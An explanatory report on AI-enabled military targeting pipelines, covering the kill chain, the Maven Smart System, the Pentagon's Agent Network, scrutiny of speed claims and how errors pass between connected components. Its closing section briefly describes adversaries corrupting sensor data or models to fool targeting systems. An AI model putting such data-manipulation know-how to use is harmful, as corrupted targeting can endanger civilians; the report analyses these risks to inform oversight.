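# AI-enabled sensing-to-targeting pipelines across military systems

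## What is a sensing-to-targeting pipeline, and where does AI enter it?

A sensing-to-targeting pipeline is a sequence of linked systems that turns sensor data into a proposed or ordered attack. It starts with cameras, radars, satellites and radio receivers and ends with a gun, an aircraft or a missile. In between, people and software work out what the sensors have picked up, where it is, whether it matters and which weapon could reach it. Armies long did all of this with maps and telephones. More recently, AI programs have begun to do parts of the work, and one program's output can become the next program's input without anyone copying it across.

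The usual terms for the steps are American. In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to find, fix, track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. These terms became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The six steps together are called the kill chain. AI entered it largely because there were too few analysts. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled in Task & Purpose that American forces left much of the information they collected unused for this reason.

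### One vehicle, six steps

Suppose an army is looking for a truck-mounted rocket launcher that hides in barns and comes out at night to fire. The steps in this example follow the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in the edition before the May 2026 revision.

In the find step, commanders state their priorities, planners turn these into a collection plan, and sensors search the areas where launchers are likely to be. Someone then nominates a potential target for a closer look. The Mitchell Institute (2023), an air power think tank, notes that a satellite passing over at intervals is less likely to catch a moving vehicle than a loitering drone with a suitable radar. AI is used here mainly for image recognition. A model trained on labelled pictures marks a shape in a video frame as "launcher" and attaches a confidence score. A related technique, anomaly detection,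 flags changes such as fresh wheel marks at a disused farm.

*What is the kill chain*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, reports that a recogniser inside DELTA, the country's battlefield information system, analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month and identifies 70 per cent of enemy equipment in real time. It gives no false-alarm rate with that figure, so readers cannot tell how often the recogniser mistakes other objects, such as tractors, for launchers.

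In the fix step, staff point more sensors at the candidate, confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough to hit it. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, its intent, which analysts infer from its movement. Image recognition helps most with identifying the type. Allegiance is harder to determine because both sides may use the same equipment. The Mitchell Institute gives the example of the Su-27 fighter, which both allies and adversaries of the United States fly.

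Fixing a target relies largely on sensor fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is where. The software decides which reports concern the same object, then merges them. Suppose a radar locates the launcher with a typical error of 100 metres and a drone's camera locates it with a typical error of 50. The textbook rule weights each report by the inverse of its squared error, so the camera gets four-fifths of the weight. The merged error is 1/√(1/100² + 1/50²), or about 45 metres, which is smaller than either sensor's error alone. But the formula holds only if the two errors are independent and both sensors saw the same vehicle. Suppose instead that the radar saw the launcher and the camera saw a milk lorry 200 metres away. Errors of this size can produce such a gap by chance, so the software could treat the two vehicles as one. The merged position would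 then lie between them, 40 metres from the lorry, with a stated error of still only about 45 metres.

Once the launcher drives off, the system follows it with a track, a running record of one detected object's position, movement and identity. The identity label comes from an earlier step. Track-matching software compares each new detection with the launcher's expected position and either adds it to the track or opens a new one. Airmen speak of keeping "custody" of a target, a term that the U.S. Air Force defined in its doctrine only this year, according to its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026). If a radar loses the target even briefly, someone must identify it again before the chain can continue, and sometimes the search has to start over. If one truck enters a tunnel and two come out, it may be unclear which one the track belongs to. Analysts can also trace a track backwards through stored data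 to find the depot the launcher came from.

By now the launcher has an identity, a position and a priority. In the target step, staff in the operations centre check it against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby, compare the weapons within reach and obtain approval. This can be the longest of the six steps. Ranking software may put the launcher above or below other candidates, and pairing software may propose a unit to attack it. In *Beyond Targeting*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) think software is well suited to one part of pairing, assigning many aircraft to many targets, because it is a scheduling problem close to the one parcel companies solve every day. They doubt that AI can reliably choose the munition and plan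 the attack, and leave that to experienced people.

In the engage step, someone confirms that the target is hostile, and the order goes to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it. Software can write and send the order. The weapon may carry its own recognition model, or it may simply fly to a point. A GBU-38, a bomb that steers by satellite navigation, depends on the coordinates from the fix step and has no camera to correct them.

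After the strike, analysts use new sensor data from the site to judge whether the launcher is out of action or needs a second strike. Image comparison also helps with this step, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect language models to speed up the handling of mission reports. The findings feed into the next round of planning, so an error at this step can carry over into the first step of that round.

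A language-model agent can work across several of the six steps. It uses a large language model to break a request into parts and call other software to carry them out. For example, it might query an image archive, run the recogniser, get options from the pairing tool and draft the order. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has announced that his department is building a network of such agents for commanders, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. This goes further than the Ukrainian ministry's account, in which AI shortens each stage without replacing any. In that account, recognition speeds up find and fix, video analysis helps with tracking, and ranking supports the choice of weapon.

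A launcher can be recognized by its appearance, but identifying a person as a target relies on other kinds of evidence and therefore other kinds of AI. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by the civilian harm monitoring group Airwars, follows a fictional man named Christo. His phone enters a monitored area, a language model translates his text message, and a scoring system uses his calls, contacts and movements to rate him seven out of ten, the threshold for classifying someone as a member of the opposing army. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. The story is advocacy, not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how different the fix step becomes when it involves judging which side a person is on.

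### Chains and webs

In the simplest case, one drone finds the launcher, one command post handles the targeting and one battery fires. The Mitchell Institute calls this a linear kill chain and stresses that it is fragile, because losing a single sensor or data link can end the attack. A kill web is a network with several sensors, command posts or weapons available for each step. If jamming cuts off the drone, a satellite or a fighter's radar takes over tracking the launcher, and if the battery is out of range, a ship may fire instead. Both arrangements are systems of systems, meaning sets of separately built and managed systems that work together.

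The main advantage of the web is that it offers many routes to a target. Three usable options at each of the six steps would give 3⁶, or 729, possible chains. The real number is smaller because some parts don't suit some targets (a radar built to follow aircraft is the wrong sensor for a truck), and each link has to carry data of the right quality in a format that the next system accepts. Still, the chain used to attack the launcher may be one that nobody has put together before. The institute acknowledges that webs will be complex, hard to manage at speed and vulnerable to attacks on their networks. It therefore wants the Air Force to buy more aircraft that can complete every step alone, such as the F-35.

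### Planned and unplanned targets

The time staff have for all this depends on whether they expected the target. In the latest public edition of US joint targeting doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) divide targeting into deliberate and dynamic. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about in advance. Some are scheduled for a set time, while others are "on call", meaning the attack is ready but waits until the target appears. Dynamic targeting covers targets of opportunity, which were either known but not on the current list or not anticipated at all.

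Timing determines whether targeting is deliberate or dynamic. The U.S. Air Force expressly calls it a mistake to treat the distinction as one between buildings and vehicles. If planners expect the launcher to use a certain road and have an attack prepared, they have done deliberate targeting against a moving vehicle, although crews will normally carry out the attack through the dynamic process. A building becomes a dynamic target when a commander wants it hit today and it is not in today's plan.

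For aircraft, deliberate planning follows a 72-hour cycle that produces an air tasking order, which sets out a day's missions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that three or four days pass between a headquarters' guidance and the strike, even when everything works. Dynamic targeting may have to finish in minutes. The steps are essentially the same, but staff do more of them in parallel and with less analysis of details such as fuse settings and the direction of attack. The Air Force accepts that this can raise the risk to civilians and its own troops. Faster software has the most to offer in dynamic targeting, where staff have the least time and preparation.

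The dynamic process used to handle few targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe its capacity as quite limited because commanders hold back only a few aircraft for it. ABC17 News quotes General Erik Kurilla, former head of US Central Command, as claiming that the system built there could "dynamically prosecute" over a thousand targets every 24 hours. The two statements may not conflict, since "dynamically" could include on-call targets that staff had prepared beforehand.

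### What makes software a decision support system

Most of the AI in the launcher's story would reach its users through an AI decision support system, which is software that uses AI to collect data, present options and pass on orders, while a person formally decides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco find no single clear definition in the literature and define these systems by six functions. The right-hand column applies each function to the launcher.

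| Function | What the software does | With the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in and connects many kinds of data, in near real time, in one knowledge base | Drone video, radar tracks and radio intercepts end up in one record |
| Generate | Produces information suited to each user's role | An artillery officer sees the launcher's rank among threats and the batteries able to hit it |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | The officer sets legal review and weapon choice to run side by side |
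| Automate | Carries out many of the steps that follow a decision | After approval, the software writes the fire order in the required format |
| Share | Gives other authorised users the knowledge base, whole or in part | An allied unit receives the position without the secret source behind it |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing information and combat systems | The order enters the battery's own software, and nobody retypes it |

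Of the six functions, interface matters most for pipelines because it lets one system write directly into another. A system with only the other five could still end at a screen, with a person reading from it and typing into another machine. The paper's example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's best-known decision support system, which can send target assignments and fire orders directly to AFATDS, the software the Army and Marine Corps use to direct artillery. The paper also suggests that a similar system could trigger mission planning for Tomahawk cruise missiles.

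They present this as a cure for slow and error-prone retyping. They report that air planners have kept target lists in spreadsheets whose versions stop matching, so crews may attack a place that has since moved to the no-strike list. A shared record would remove that danger. But they also warn that people may check less when they assume the software has already checked. Retyping was a poor safeguard, but it required someone to read the coordinates. When one system writes data directly into another, a wrong position arrives in the same format as a right one, and the receiving software may have nothing to check it against.

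### Weapon, support system, pipeline

An autonomous weapon, once a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. The US directive of January 2023 covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise judgement, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

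A decision support system produces a recommendation or, once a person approves, a message, but does not fire a weapon. For this reason, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, treat it separately from weapons and argue that a criticism of one type of system does not always apply to another. The term "decision support system" itself covers many functions. Their example, MetaConstellation from the software company Palantir, combines image recognition, text analysis, alerts based on users' own rules and a tool for asking questions in plain English.

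A pipeline is an arrangement of systems that may include a support system, an autonomous weapon, or both. If the support system passes the launcher's position to a howitzer crew, the pipeline includes no autonomous weapon. If it instead passes the position to a drone that searches the area and picks out the launcher by itself, the pipeline includes both. Wood and colleagues' advice to name the exact system is sound but incomplete, because someone could follow it by examining the recogniser, the support system and the drone separately without ever examining the connections between them.

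A pipeline may connect a recogniser from one company, fusion software from another, a support system from a third and artillery software that the army has used for decades. Each component may have passed its own tests, but the people who tested the recogniser measured how often it labels pictures correctly and had no particular reason to ask what a howitzer battery would do with the label. The central question about these pipelines is what changes when a military joins components that different teams built and approved separately.

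## Which pipelines are in use, and how much faster are they?

The best documented sensing-to-targeting pipeline is the American Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, a much narrower effort to apply machine learning to drone video, which started in April 2017 under Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Cameron Stanley, a former head of the project who now runs the Pentagon's AI office, explained in a public demonstration in March 2026 that people who stare at a screen for 16 hours a day get tired and miss things. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes him as saying the original aim was to have AI "tip and cue the right systems", meaning that software would detect something in one sensor's data and direct attention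 to it.

Google was the first technology partner for Project Maven, the government's program. It withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. Besides labelling video, Palantir's platform, which it sells to the government as the Maven Smart System, put objects on a shared map, followed them and recommended weapons. Around 2022 the Pentagon divided responsibility for most of the work between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and maps, and its own Chief Digital and AI Office.

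Much of Maven's change into a targeting tool took place at the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that first tried the system in August 2020. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that this test did not go especially well, although a colonel involved said it had shown "the art of the possible". Maven became central to the corps's targeting by 2022 because soldiers and software engineers worked together and changed the software as they used it. Because the software kept changing, any measurement of Maven applies only to the version tested.

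### From a picture to a fire order

Tom's Hardware reports that Palantir's demonstrations show a platform that draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals. Recognition models trained on millions of labelled images find and classify objects. Yellow boxes mark potential targets on the screen, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. A component called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes a munition for each target and an aircraft, ship or battery to deliver it.

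In his March demonstration, Stanley turned an object on the map into a "detection" with three mouse clicks. The detection moved into a workflow, the software proposed courses of action, and the operator could pick one and send it for execution. Stanley stressed that all this happened in one system, whereas decision-makers had previously watched eight or nine. By September he was saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

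Maven links directly to AFATDS, the artillery software, so a detection can pass from a drone's camera to an artillery battery through connected systems, with people approving it along the way. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, notes that besides Palantir's software, Maven uses Claude, a language model from Anthropic, a company the Pentagon has labelled a supply chain risk.

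The demonstration is weak evidence of how the system performs in a war, because an enthusiastic customer gave it at the supplier's own event. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that it resembled an "extended Palantir commercial" and left out part of what the platform does. The official also rejected the conclusion many viewers drew from it, that AI was running the war in the Middle East.

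### Did Maven become a program of record?

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg signed a memo ordering officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. Programs of record have their own line in the US defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, which experimental programs lack. Under the memo, administration and oversight were to move from the NGA to the Chief Digital and AI Office, and the Army was to handle the contracts. The Pentagon's research and engineering directorate was to take over as authorizing official, the role that decides whether a system is secure enough to run.

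DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) places Feinberg's order within Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors, commanders and weapons. That plan describes a kill web on the largest scale, and the memo raises the option of a single office for the plan, which would include Maven. A former senior defense official warned that if Maven became the main platform of such a web, the Pentagon would be tied to Palantir for a decade. The official also distinguished software for sharing intelligence from software for command. Directing attacks from Maven is very different from taking candidate targets from it for people to review.

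Whether the Pentagon met the deadline is unclear. In August an official said that the department "is continuing to evaluate programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026), which suggests the matter may not have been settled. Leaders had also suggested a different program of record that would merge Maven with a second data system. On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, still described the transition as something Feinberg had ordered.

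The order is public, but later statements do not confirm that it was completed. The Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. The announcement, relayed in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), lists Maven among the digital programs the office supports, but "program" there need not mean a program of record. On 24 November, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) again mentioned only the directive. Pentagon spokespersons would not tell Vincent who was running Maven, and an anonymous source said that the director appointed in the summer had left the post. Feinberg's memo also allowed for delay, since the research and engineering directorate could move dates if a task threatened delivery to the troops.

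Several headlines in 2026 reported program-of-record status as a fact when Feinberg had only ordered it. Palantir had already stated in 2024 that Project Maven moved to the NGA in 2023 and became a program of record there, under the name Maven. That program supplied computing infrastructure and AI to the wider effort, whereas the March memo concerns the Maven Smart System. When DefenseScoop asked how the two transitions differed, the Pentagon declined to comment.

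The money has not waited for the paperwork. Palantir's contract of May 2024 was worth up to $480 million over five years, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 then asked for more than $1.5 billion to widen access to Maven. (The $13 billion in the headline of the Tom's Hardware article is not Maven's budget. The article's own text gives $13.4 billion for all the Pentagon's AI and autonomy spending in fiscal 2026, most of it for drones.)

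Use of Maven has grown just as quickly. The NGA's director counted 20,000 active users in 2025. Harper reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, could open accounts from 1 October. These figures are a poor guide to how much Maven is used for targeting, because many users do other work. The Marines, for example, now file their routine situation reports through a Maven application.

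The missing confirmation matters because the new status, Feinberg wrote, would ensure rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for performance. Emelia Probasco of CSET, who is largely favourable to Maven, told DefenseScoop that formal training had been missing because Maven was not a program of record, and the services do not take on such tasks until a system becomes one. She also thinks Maven would not have grown so fast under the usual rules. By her account, tens of thousands of people began using the system before the Pentagon had set up the usual training for them.

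### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents intended to work across its existing data and command systems. It is the second of seven "pace-setting projects" in the department's AI strategy. According to the announcement, as relayed in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026), the agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into structured options for commanders "within seconds". Stanley's office leads the project with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe.

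MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting". The latter could mean forecasting where a rocket launcher will next appear or, much more contentiously, who will become a fighter. The Pentagon also wants to offer agents through one common network, so that units do not have to build their own, and to use both established contractors and newcomers. If that works, agents from different companies will pass results to one another, and there will be more connections to test.

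The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", along with accelerated timelines, to ensure that the network performs its mission and meets American legal and ethical obligations. The wording does not commit it to a pass mark, an outside evaluator or publication of the results. Assurances about the human role also differ. Stanley spoke of human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision", while MeriTalk describes a plan to keep humans in supervisory roles. A supervisor may watch a process and step in when something looks wrong, which is less than judging each target. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, notes continuing concern over the power and governance of such AI agents.

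### Ukraine, Israel, NATO and China

According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the Ukrainian, Israeli and Chinese systems that journalists and researchers have described all gather intelligence from many sources and sort it to support decisions, usually about targets. The systems differ in what they connect, and even more in how much outsiders can find out about them.

Ukraine's DELTA is the system most similar to Maven. It gives units a shared picture of the battlefield, and artillery and drone crews can act on the positions its recogniser finds. The defence ministry publishes some performance figures for the recogniser, which is more than most governments do, but it is reporting on its own product.

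Israel's two best-known systems propose different kinds of target. Gospel suggests buildings and other sites to attack, mainly from the air. Lavender rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, so it relies on personal data, such as phone contacts, more than on pictures of vehicles. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to journalists. The Israeli army disputes their account and calls Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence sources.

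NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. The system can combine data and planning, but national forces have to carry out the attack because member states own nearly all the weapons. The purchase is much better documented than the system's use. For China, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention only experiments with strategic and tactical decision support. Such experiments do not show that field units rely on the software, and China has fought no recent war that could produce figures like the Ukrainian or American ones.

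### What the speed claims measure

Nearly all the public numbers on speed concern Maven. They measure different things, though people often quote them together as if they described one improvement.

| Claim | Who made it | What it counts | Compared with | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people do the work of 2,000 | Researchers, about the XVIII Airborne Corps in 2022 | Staff needed for targeting | Staff in the Iraq war of 2003 | Partial: a 2024 analysis by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory |
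| 1,000 recommendations an hour | Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth of the NGA | Recommendations Maven can generate | Nothing stated | None known |
| 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours against Iran | A press report, with no official named | Targets "processed" | Nothing stated | None known |
| Over 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours | Defense Department officials | Targets identified and bombed | Nothing stated | None known |
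| 13,000 targets in 38 days | Cameron Stanley | Targets struck with Maven's help | Nothing stated | None known |
| Hours or days reduced to seconds | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command | Unspecified "processes" | Earlier practice | None known |

The best-supported claim is about staffing, not time. If 20 people really matched the output of 2,000, each did a hundred times as much. CSET and the Applied Physics Laboratory did not make the software, which gives their analysis some weight, but they depended on access to the people using it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that they chose Maven as their baseline because it was the system they could study most directly.

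The harder problem is that the comparison sets a corps headquarters in 2022, which was not itself fighting a war, against the staff of an invasion 19 years earlier. Communications, sensors and guided weapons all improved in between, so AI cannot account for the whole saving. The tasks may differ as well. The corps planned for artillery and missiles, whereas the 2003 campaign relied heavily on aircraft, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write are significantly more complex to plan for. A count of headquarters staff also omits the engineers who maintain the software and the people who labelled its training images. The saving may still be very large, but one comparison of this sort is too little evidence for their suggestion that "20 do the work of 2,000" improvements are available in other military processes.

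The figure of 1,000 recommendations an hour comes from a speech at a Palantir conference, reported by The Register and cited by Tom's Hardware. It is the number of recommendations the software can generate, not the number of targets approved or struck, and it doesn't show how many of them an experienced officer would reject.

The figures from the war with Iran are closer to real use, and they are far lower. A thousand targets in the first 24 hours is about 42 an hour. Tom's Hardware takes that count from SpaceNews and says only that Maven "reportedly" enabled it. The officials' figure in Terrill's article, more than 2,000 in 96 hours, is about 21 an hour, and Stanley's 13,000 in 38 days is about 14. If all three counts define a target the same way, which nobody has shown, the pace was highest on the first day and then dropped. A target list prepared before the war would produce that pattern,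 since planners can spend months on deliberate targets. Software that helps to work through such a list on the first day has not found a thousand new targets. General Kurilla's earlier claim of over a thousand targets a day has the same problem.

At 1,000 recommendations an hour, Maven would have needed 13 hours to generate one for every target the United States struck in 38 days. This suggests that something other than Maven's speed limited the pace of the campaign, whether human review, the supply of aircraft and munitions, or a shortage of recommendations worth acting on. Published figures do not show which of these was the limit.

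The claim that hours have become minutes or seconds may hold for the work that software does but not for the whole time from first detection to strike. Stanley said at his demonstration that the sequence on the screen used to take hours, which is believable for work that once meant copying data between eight or nine systems. If software handles a share *p* of the total time and does that share *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose a strike takes ten hours, four of them spent on work that software can do. Software that is a hundred times faster cuts those four hours to 2.4 minutes, but the strike still takes just over six hours, so the whole process is only about 1.7 times faster. The gain may be large for an artillery battery already in range, because the remaining steps may be short, but it will be smaller for an aircraft that has to fly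 to the target.

None of these figures measures accuracy, because a count of targets processed includes mistaken targets as well as correct ones. If a system made 1,000 recommendations an hour and 95 per cent were right, it would produce 50 wrong ones every hour. At 80 per cent, it would produce 200. These percentages are hypothetical, because the officials who supplied the speed figures gave no error rates.

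## How does an error in one component reach the decision to strike?

The usual first estimate of a kill chain's reliability is the product of its steps' success rates, which assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently of one another. If six steps each work 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. About one attack in four then fails at some step, even though each step looks reliable by itself.

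*Probabilistic Models for Military Kill Chains* (Adams, Kyer and colleagues, 2025), funded by the Pentagon's operational test office, builds a family of models on this idea. In its demonstration, find, fix and track each succeed 90 per cent of the time, and target, engage and assess each succeed 80 per cent of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 37 per cent for the whole chain. The formula doesn't strictly require the steps to be independent, because each rate is the chance that a step succeeds once the step before it has succeeded. The tracking rate therefore has to come from targets that staff had already fixed correctly, and a tracker's score from some other test may be the wrong number to use. In another version, which treats several of the rates as uncertain, the result falls to 25 per cent, largely because tracking succeeds slightly less than half the time under the chosen settings.

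In these models, each step either succeeds and the chain continues, or fails and the chain stops. That suits a jammed radio or a missed detection, but a wrong identification doesn't stop the chain. If the recogniser labels a milk lorry as a rocket launcher, every later step can still work correctly: the tracking software follows the lorry, the pairing software picks a suitable weapon and the missile hits. Adams and colleagues plan to allow more than two outcomes per step. To study accidents, the models would need an outcome in which a step produces a wrong result and passes it on as correct.

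### More paths to the same lorry

A kill web is much more likely than a single chain to complete an attack because it has several options for each step. If each of the six steps has three options that each work 95 per cent of the time and fail independently, a step fails only when all three options fail, which happens once in 8,000 attempts. The chance of completing the attack then rises from 74 per cent with one option per step to 99.9 per cent.

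Suppose the fix step has labelled the milk lorry as a launcher and every part of the web has received the label. If nobody re-examines it, only tracking, targeting and engagement remain before a strike. The attack goes through 86 per cent of the time along a single chain (0.95³) and more than 99.9 per cent of the time in the web. The web's extra paths make an attack more likely to be completed, whether or not the label is correct.

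Adams and colleagues leave webs to later work. *Applying New Metrics to Detect and Enumerate Kill Paths* (Beeker, Bricio-Neto and colleagues, 2025) treats the battlefield as a graph and counts the routes through it. The count measures whether a force can finish an attack, which is useful to a planner who fears losing a satellite, but a force can have hundreds of routes to an object it has misidentified. A web improves identification only if someone uses the spare sensors to check the label and those sensors don't make the same mistake as the first.

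### What a second check is worth

The share of a detector's detections that are correct depends partly on how rare real targets are. In an invented example, an area contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. A detector finds 95 per cent of the real targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. It therefore produces 95 correct detections and, from the other 9,900 objects, 198 false alarms, so only 32 per cent of its detections are correct. The share is low because real targets are rare, not because the detector is bad. If there were 10 real targets instead of 100, less than 5 per cent of the same detector's detections would be correct.

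The army adds a second check with the same rates as the detector. If its mistakes are independent of the detector's, it passes 95 per cent of the real targets and 2 per cent of the false alarms. But if both rely on the same outdated map, the second check might pass half of the false alarms, because the map's errors affect both.

| Stage | Real targets on the list | False alarms on the list | Share of the list that is correct |
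|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| With an independent second check | about 90 | about 4 | 96% |
| With a second check that uses the same outdated data | about 90 | 99 | 48% |

Before any check, the odds that a given object is a target are 1 to 99. A positive result multiplies the odds by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. An independent second check multiplies them by 47.5 again. The check with the shared map multiplies them by only 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, so it has lost nearly all its value as evidence. The screen may not show this, and software that assumes the checks are independent will report 96 per cent confidence in the list even though fewer than half the objects on it are targets.

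In a common-mode failure, one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail together. The cause can be a shared map, a satellite navigation signal, the training data behind two recognisers or the AI model itself. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) warns that groups of AI agents built on one or two underlying models can fail in this way. Maven has been in roughly that position. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Anthropic's Claude had powered all of its language-model functions, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, conceded that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". He was talking about the difficulty of replacing a supplier, but relying on one model can also weaken checks. If one agent summarises reports and another uses the same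 model to review the summary, the review may repeat the summary's misreading.

### How errors cross from one system to the next

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which produced the kill-chain story with Airwars, describes such a chain as different algorithms that "build off of each other and feed into one another". *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research from several fields, finds that errors can grow as one agent's output becomes another's input, and that people then struggle to trace them. Richard and colleagues add that an error gains authority from each agent that relays it, and that whether it grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. They draw this from research on AI agents in general, and nobody has yet tested it under command-and-control conditions. However, the ways errors pass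 between components are fairly concrete, and several predate AI.

A record that was correct when entered can be wrong by the time someone uses it. Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine*, citing Bloomberg, reports that before the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, an analyst had noted the site's new use in a tool that nobody had linked to the main target database. Linking the two would have helped, but links also create more copies of each error, so if a database feeds ten systems, there are ten copies to correct. Richard and colleagues point to work on AI agents in which old and updated entries sit side by side in memory and the agent cannot determine which is authoritative. Even after someone withdraws a false record, a summary based on it may remain in use, as may orders based on that summary.

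Fusion software can also count one report twice. Suppose a drone's camera locates the launcher with a typical error of 50 metres, and its report reaches the software both directly and through an allied headquarters. If the software treats these as independent reports, it will calculate an error of 50/√2, or about 35 metres, while the real error is still 50. Four copies would bring the calculated error down to 25. A more cautious method, covariance intersection, allows for possible overlap between reports and would leave the figure at 50. But it discards information when the reports really are independent, so it would also give 50 for the radar and camera that earlier had a merged error of 45 metres. Double counting becomes harder to spot as the number of sources grows, and CSIS relays that US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 of them in 2024.

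Measures of uncertainty can also be lost or misread as they pass between components. A recogniser may give an object a score of 0.7, and the next program may accept everything above 0.6 and record only "launcher". The record then no longer distinguishes that object from one that scored 0.99. In another case, the fusion software might report an error of 50 metres, meaning that the target lies within that distance half the time. If the artillery software assumes the target lies within 50 metres nine times out of ten, it will underestimate the error. The nine-in-ten radius is about 91 metres if errors follow the same bell curve in every direction. Similarly, an officer who hears that the invented detector has a 95 per cent hit rate may take each detection as 95 per cent certain, when only 32 per cent of detections are correct.

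A near miss in the spring of 2026 seems to have involved this loss of doubt. The account comes from anonymous sources who spoke to CNN, and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* notes that the Pentagon has issued no statement. An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. American forces prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air when officials realised that the threat wasn't real, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or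 which chatbot the analyst had used. A person, rather than an automated pipeline, moved the error from one step to the next. But the second step put the claim in a format that readers treat with much less suspicion than a chatbot's answer, without adding any evidence for it.

A component that worked well in testing can perform worse when conditions change. In 2024 Maven's algorithms reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60 per cent of the time in good weather and 30 per cent in snow, according to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. Those figures are old, and CSIS describes large improvements since, but they illustrate how much weather can affect accuracy. If snow halved the hit rate of the invented detector without changing its number of false alarms, the share of its detections that were correct would fall from 32 to 19 per cent. Snow would also affect any second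 check that relied on the same kind of camera. A software update can have a comparable effect. If a retrained recogniser gives higher scores, a ranking program with a fixed cut-off will let through objects that it used to reject, even though the ranking program itself has not changed.

An enemy can create the conditions for error on purpose, using long-used methods such as decoys and false radio traffic. Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI adds no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability, though interference with data and models matters more once forces depend on them. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* identifies a particular risk in mixing military sensor data with commercial and public sources, and warns that someone who corrupts data only to fool a targeting system may harm civilians. Deception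 also makes it especially unreliable to multiply error rates as if they were independent. Random faults in a camera and a radar seldom coincide, but a competent opponent looks for one false signal that will fool both, or for one source that feeds several systems.

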